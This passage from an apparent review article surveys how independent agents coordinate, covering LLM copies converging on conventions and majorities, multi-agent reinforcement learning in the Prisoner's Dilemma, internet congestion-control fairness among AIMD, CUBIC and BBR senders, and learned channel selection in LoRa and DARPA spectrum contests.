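The bias also affects how easily a convention can change. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one letter and then added agents that always played the other. The share of these agents needed to switch the whole population ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on the less favored letter sometimes switched without any such agents.

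### Agreement among a thousand agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, describes an experiment with much larger groups. Öz reported on it in August 2026 in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The agents had far more information than those in the letter game. They also had no reward and nothing to learn from.

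Half the agents started with each of two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z". The program then picked one agent at a time and showed it the current choices of all the others, listed under random names. The prompt called the others "friends" and asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. It did not include an instruction to agree, and it left out the agent's own current choice and all earlier rounds.

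Nine of the ten models tested followed the same curve. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. An agent then chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0.5 chooses that option 55% of the time, and one with a β of 3.75 chooses it 82%.

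Small majorities grow only if β is greater than 1, and complete agreement requires a larger β. When all the others agree, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. This number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. If β is below that threshold, the waiting time for complete agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

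For most models, β also falls as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that the largest group that can reliably agree is about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The result for 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits, so current models may well have higher limits still.

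The experiment shows that copies of a model tend to follow a majority they can see, but independent learners can't see one. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination rather than an ability to work together on complex tasks.

### Is shared training data a prior agreement?

In each of these two experiments, all the agents were copies of the same model. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let their agents choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on A, because nearly every copy picked A before it had any experience. The agents therefore started with a convention that nobody had intended to give them.

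Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, extend this doubt to the learning itself. The models' training data probably include the scientific literature on coordination games, so the agents may be reproducing its results. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Fewer predicted that play would converge on one choice.

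In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful letter would make it harder for the population to agree on one, because different pairs succeed first with different letters. A memorized script also would not explain why stubborn minorities can overturn a convention.

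These arguments show that the agents respond to what happens in the game, but not that they start without an agreement. Training gave all the copies the same habit of repeating after success and switching after failure, and the same lopsided response to two mismatches. Lauer and Riedmiller had to specify a common learning rule and a common way of breaking ties for their optimistic learners, whereas here both came with the model. People have something similar, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

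Experiments that combine different models could separate what agents learn from what they share. Flint Ashery and colleagues left such experiments for future work. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the question with models that differ from one another and can't communicate. It uses the idea of a focal point, an option that people expect others to choose because it stands out. If two players win only by naming the same option out of 100, random choices succeed 1% of the time, but a focal point can make success likely. According to the paper, two capable models may still fail to coordinate if different options stand out to them.

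*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) removes both messages and past rounds, so the agents have nothing to learn from. It compares the results of copies of the same model with the Nash equilibrium in which players randomize independently. If the copies do better, their coordination must have another source, and their shared training is an obvious candidate.

In some of that paper's games, both players gain by choosing differently, so a shared preference for one option hurts them. Suppose two copies of a model each independently pick the first of two options 90% of the time. They match 82% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. If they need to differ, as two radios choosing channels do, they succeed only 18% of the time. Shared training therefore helps agents coordinate only when they should all do the same thing.

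### Training against varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained a varied rather than uniform population of agents to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The agents are small recurrent networks that learned only this game, although VentureBeat described the method as training "an LLM agent".

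Each agent saw both players' past moves and its own rewards. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, which consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

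With this mixture of partners, agents trained by either of two methods came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners, or if they trained with the full mixture but received a description of their partner at the start of each game.

The explanation has three steps, and Weis and colleagues tested each one separately:

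1. An agent that meets many fixed strategies learns to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best response.
2. Another agent can exploit this flexibility. Trained against a frozen copy of the first agent, it learned to behave so that the copy's best response was to cooperate, while it kept more than an equal share of the reward for itself.
3. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

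An agent that knows its partner's identity from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner has nothing to exploit and the process never begins. As a result, these agents cooperated more when they knew less about each other. The last step was less reliable with A2C, a standard actor-critic method. Pairs of A2C exploiters moved toward cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

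These agents need to see each other's moves because they infer a partner's strategy from what the partner did. The learners in each experiment also had the same kind of network, training method and mixture of opponents. With the method that Weis and colleagues introduced, they had also learned to predict play from 200,000 games between random strategies before they met each other. The fixed strategies varied but did not learn, and the experiment did not pair learners that followed different rules.

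## Deployed systems: internet congestion control and shared radio bands

When computers send more data over an internet link than it can carry, packets queue at the router, and some are lost. Each sender must choose a rate without knowing how many others use the link, how fast they send or what rules they follow. It can rely only on the acknowledgments for its own packets, which show how long each packet took and whether any went missing. The software that adjusts the rate is called congestion control, and it makes the internet the largest working example of agents that adjust to each other without observing each other directly.

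Most of this software applies a fixed formula and does not learn, so a sender reacts to congestion the same way however often it has met it before. The internet therefore shows what agents can do with rules that engineers gave them, but provides little evidence about whether they could have found such rules themselves.

### Adding slowly and cutting by half

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) studies senders that share one bottleneck. In each round, the network returns one bit showing whether the total load is too high. Each sender then changes its rate x to a + bx, with one pair of constants for increases and another for decreases. Under additive increase and multiplicative decrease (AIMD), a sender adds a constant to its rate unless the bit shows that the load is too high, in which case it multiplies its rate by a fraction,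 such as one half.

Suppose two senders have rates of 10 and 50 on a link with a capacity of 60. Both halve their rates, then add equal amounts until the link is full again. The last column is Chiu and Jain's fairness index, (Σx)² / (nΣx²), where x is each sender's rate and n is the number of senders. The index is 1 when all rates are equal.

| | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
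| Link full | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Both halve | 5 | 25 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Link full | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Both halve | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Link full | 25 | 35 | 10 | 0.97 |

Each time both senders halve their rates, the gap between them also halves, and the equal additions that follow leave it unchanged. The senders approach equal shares, although neither knows the other's rate. If they subtracted a constant instead of halving, the gap would stay at 40. If they also increased their rates by multiplying, sender 2 would always be five times as fast. Chiu and Jain prove that a linear rule based only on the bit must have a multiplicative decrease and an additive part in its increase, and that a purely additive increase reaches fairness fastest.

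The proof assumes that all senders receive the same bit, react to it in the same round and use the same constants. If the senders' rates were 10 and 50 and only the slower one noticed the overload, it would drop to 5, and the gap would grow from 40 to 45. Chiu and Jain warn that they can't guarantee convergence when feedback reaches senders at very different intervals or with very different delays. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call uniform feedback a "well-known unrealistic assumption".

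### Senders that differ

Two senders that detect congestion at the same time but differ in some other way can still settle into a steady pattern with unequal shares. The rates below follow from AIMD arithmetic on the same link.

| Difference | Sender 1 when the link is full | Sender 2 when the link is full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Sender 2 cuts by 30% instead of 50% | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Sender 2 adds twice as much per round | 20 | 40 |
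| Sender 2 has half the round-trip time | 12 | 48 |
| Sender 2 always sends at 50 | 10 | 50 |

Reno, an older internet standard, uses the 50% cut, and CUBIC, the default in Linux, uses the 30% cut. CUBIC also speeds up along a curve instead of in equal steps, but the second row leaves that out to isolate the effect of the smaller cut.

In the fourth row, both senders follow Reno's rule, which adds about one packet per round trip to the amount of data in flight. Sender 1 waits twice as long for each acknowledgment, so it adds packets half as often, and each added packet raises its rate by half as much. Its rate therefore climbs a quarter as fast, only because it is farther away. The stubborn sender in the last row never gives up any bandwidth, and, as in Shah and Marden's theorems, its partner's rule cannot make it do so.

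### How CUBIC and BBR detect congestion

CUBIC treats a lost packet as the sign of congestion. It speeds up until the router's buffer overflows, cuts its rate and starts again. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead builds a model of the path. It estimates the available bandwidth from the highest recent delivery rate, and the delay without a queue from the shortest recent round trip, according to the current specification, *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026). Multiplying the two gives the amount of data the path can hold before a queue forms, about 125 packets at 50 megabits per second (Mbps) and 30 milliseconds. BBR tries to keep roughly that much in flight. Occasionally it sends 25% faster to see whether more gets through, and it stops when the delivery rate levels off or losses exceed 2%.

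Each rule can distort the signals the other relies on. CUBIC keeps the buffer full, so BBR can rarely measure the path without a queue. BBR's faster bursts can cause packet losses, which BBR tolerates but which make CUBIC slow down. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1% of packets lost, CUBIC can sustain at most 3 Mbps, however fast the link is.

BBR's designers therefore took the older rules into account. A BBR sender waits two to three seconds between bursts, or at most 63 round trips if that is shorter. They chose these limits so that a Reno or CUBIC sender with a 30-millisecond round trip could still reach 25 Mbps, enough for high-resolution video.

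BBR senders also follow a shared rule. A sender that has gone five seconds without measuring a lower delay cuts its data in flight to half of what the path can hold, for at least 200 milliseconds, so that the queue can drain. The specification requires every sender to use the same five-second interval "to allow coordination with other BBR flows". When the queue drains, they all measure a low delay at about the same moment, so their timers restart together. This reduces their throughput by about 2%. The designers randomized the waits between bursts to improve fairness.

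### Measured shares

Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, ran all three versions of BBR against CUBIC on a national test network. The links were either 10 Mbps with a 40-millisecond round trip or 50 Mbps with a 30-millisecond round trip, and the buffers held from 1 to 64 times as much data as the path. Each run lasted 1,000 seconds, but they counted only the last 400, and they repeated each experiment three times.

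| Version | Share against CUBIC, shallow buffer | Share against CUBIC, deep buffer |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 (2016) | More than fair | Less than fair |
| BBRv2 (2019) | Less than fair | Less than fair |
| BBRv3 (2023) | Close to fair | Less than fair |

For BBRv1, a formula by Ware and colleagues predicts the share p left for the senders that react to loss:

p = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

Here X is the buffer's size as a multiple of what the path holds, q is its size in packets and N is the number of BBR senders. In Sarpkaya and colleagues' tests against a single CUBIC or Reno sender, the formula's typical error was about seven percentage points. On the faster link with X = 8, where the buffer holds about 1,000 packets, the formula gives one CUBIC sender a 43% share against one BBR sender and 40% against ten, when an equal share would be 9%. The number of CUBIC senders doesn't appear in the formula,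 so nine of them facing one BBR sender would split the same 43%. BBRv1 has no signal from which to infer the number of CUBIC senders.

Whether BBRv3 is fairer than earlier versions depends on the test. An earlier study with a 100-millisecond round trip found it less fair than BBRv1 in a shallow buffer, the opposite of Sarpkaya and colleagues' result. They suggest that CUBIC recovers slowly from losses over such a long path, which gives BBRv3 time to take over. In their test of five BBR senders against five others on a 100 Mbps link, BBRv3 was slightly less fair than BBRv2.

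On home networks, fairness can also depend on the router. *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (Shrestha, Pokhrel and Kua, 2025) found that CUBIC often dominated BBRv3 on a wireless test bed when the router had a single first-in, first-out queue. Giving each connection its own queue restored fairness without changing either sender's rule.

A sender that slows down earlier than its competitors tends to get a smaller share of the link. *TCP ROCCET* (2025) describes a version of CUBIC that also slows down when delay rises. Ordinary CUBIC crowds this version out of the buffer, and against BBRv3 it always gets less than 30% of the link. By contrast, two CUBIC senders, or two BBRv3 senders, divide a link almost equally.

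BBRv3 is still the newest version. Its lead developer, Neal Cardwell, said in September 2025 that there was no further release to announce, replying to a question from Ahsan (2025) in *BBR v3 latest status*. The specification is still a draft, last revised on July 6, 2026, according to the IETF's *Congestion Control Working Group (ccwg)* page.

### Standards as prior agreements

*Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst, contains guidelines from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Designers must test a new congestion control rule against the standard ones and check whether it could starve them of bandwidth. One aim is to avoid an "arms race" between competing protocols. The guidelines don't require equal shares or set a general limit on how much harm is acceptable.

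Designers also don't have to wait for a standards body to approve an algorithm before deploying it. A research paper described CUBIC in 2008, and Linux made it the default years before the IETF adopted it as a proposed standard in 2023. BBR spread in a similar way. Sarpkaya and colleagues, citing a 2019 census, report that it accounts for about 40% of internet traffic. Millions of senders thus follow the same rule because they run the same software, often before that rule becomes a standard.

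The internet's success in sharing capacity is hard to interpret because senders use common data formats and acknowledgments, mostly follow one of a few congestion control rules, and sometimes send traffic through routers that enforce fairness. Many connections also end before they meet congestion, as Duke and Fairhurst note. There is no comparable internet whose senders started without these agreements, so traffic records can't show how much each factor contributes to orderly sharing. Researchers can vary one rule at a time on test networks, but the senders in Sarpkaya and colleagues' tests all had long files to transfer, unlike much real traffic.

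### Controllers that learn

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues presented in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network trained by PPO in a simulated network. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), it used 93% of a link whose capacity kept changing, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC did. But the reward depends only on the sender's own packets, so it doesn't directly encourage Aurora to share a link fairly. *Fair-Aurora* compares ways of adding fairness when several Aurora senders compete.

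*Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) reports less favorable results from a broader comparison of learned controllers with CUBIC and BBRv3. The learned controllers coped well with losses not caused by congestion, but all of them underperformed when bandwidth and delay changed during a connection. Aurora's 93% may therefore not carry over to conditions unlike those of its test. Training also adds a new way for controllers' rules to differ, since two controllers with the same design may behave differently if they were trained in different simulators.

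### Radios that learn which channel works

Small battery-powered devices such as sensors often use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system in unlicensed bands. In Rennes, France, Moy and Besson gave one device on a working LoRa network a bandit algorithm for choosing among three channels. The algorithm counts an acknowledgment from the network as a success. To each channel's success rate it adds a bonus, larger for channels the device has tried less, and it picks the channel with the highest total.

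*A survey on multi-player bandits* reports that after only 129 transmissions the device was doing twice as well as devices that choose at random. The counts in *Decentralized Spectrum Learning for IoT Wireless Networks Collision Mitigation* (2019) suggest a smaller gain by that point. In the table, the success counts and the number of attempts on the last channel are calculated from the published rates and the total.

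| Channel | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 61 | 7 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| All | 129 | 9 | 7% |

Choosing channels at random would succeed 5.5% of the time, the average of the three channels' rates, and would have given about seven successes instead of nine. The factor of two comes from comparing 5.5% with the 11.5% the device could expect once it used channel 1 almost exclusively. The 11.5% estimate is based on only seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%.

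The trial provides even less evidence about coordination. *Reinforcement Learning for Physical Layer Communications* (2021) explains that the experimenters could not tell whether failures came from other LoRa devices, other kinds of radio, jamming or poor reception. A device may avoid channel 0 only because that channel works poorly at its location. The trial also had only one known learner in the field, so it could not show what happens when many devices learn at once and all move to channel 1.

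Later tests used similar methods on real devices. In *A Lightweight Transmission Parameter Selection Scheme Using Reinforcement Learning for LoRaWAN* (2022), devices used only basic arithmetic to choose a channel and a spreading factor, a setting that trades speed for range. They delivered more of their messages than devices using the other schemes tested, and avoided collisions even with Wi-SUN, a different type of network in the same band. *Schwarz Information Criterion Aided MAB for Resource Allocation in Dynamic LoRa System* (2025) reports higher success rates and lower energy use than with a standard bandit method when network conditions change.

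### The DARPA challenge

The US defense research agency DARPA ran two contests for radios that had to share a band. Fifteen teams competed in the final of the first, in March 2014 (DARPA, *Spectrum Challenge Final Event Helps Pave the Way*, 2014). They had to get their signals through "without direct coordination or spectrum preplanning" (Space Daily, *Spectrum Challenge Final Event Helps Pave the Way*, 2014).

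In its second contest, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, DARPA let the radios exchange messages. US Ignite's *Spectrum Collaboration Challenge Championship Dominates MWC LA Stage* reports that ten teams with independently designed networks reached the final, which ran on an emulator with 128 radios. *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, explains that each network had to announce which frequencies it would use and when. The networks sent these messages in a common language over wires, so the messages always arrived. The emulator synchronized the networks' clocks, and the scoring rewarded a team for other teams' throughput as well as its own.

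In *DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge $2 Million Dollar Championship Video*, DARPA's program manager said that the teams fit in 3.5 times more signals than was possible at the time. Nobody knows how much of this gain came from the messages, because the organizers provided no way to switch them off.

Stojadinovic and colleagues later built a simpler test with pairs of real radios and 32 channels. Each pair chose a channel at random in every one-second slot. In half the tests, the pairs also learned each other's choices from advance announcements, and a pair that shared its channel with N others transmitted with probability 1/(N + 1). The announcements raised throughput by about 5% of the theoretical maximum with 8 pairs and by more than 12% with 40. In theory, random choice alone delivers about 80% of the maximum with 8 pairs and 29% with 40, so the announcements improved throughput by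 nearly half with 40 pairs.

But these radios learned nothing from their own collisions. If each of 8 pairs instead stayed on the first channel it had to itself, as in musical chairs, they would all settle within a few slots and deliver well over 95% of the maximum over a minute, without any announcements. With 40 pairs and 32 channels, there are too few channels for each pair to have its own, so some pairs would have to take turns.
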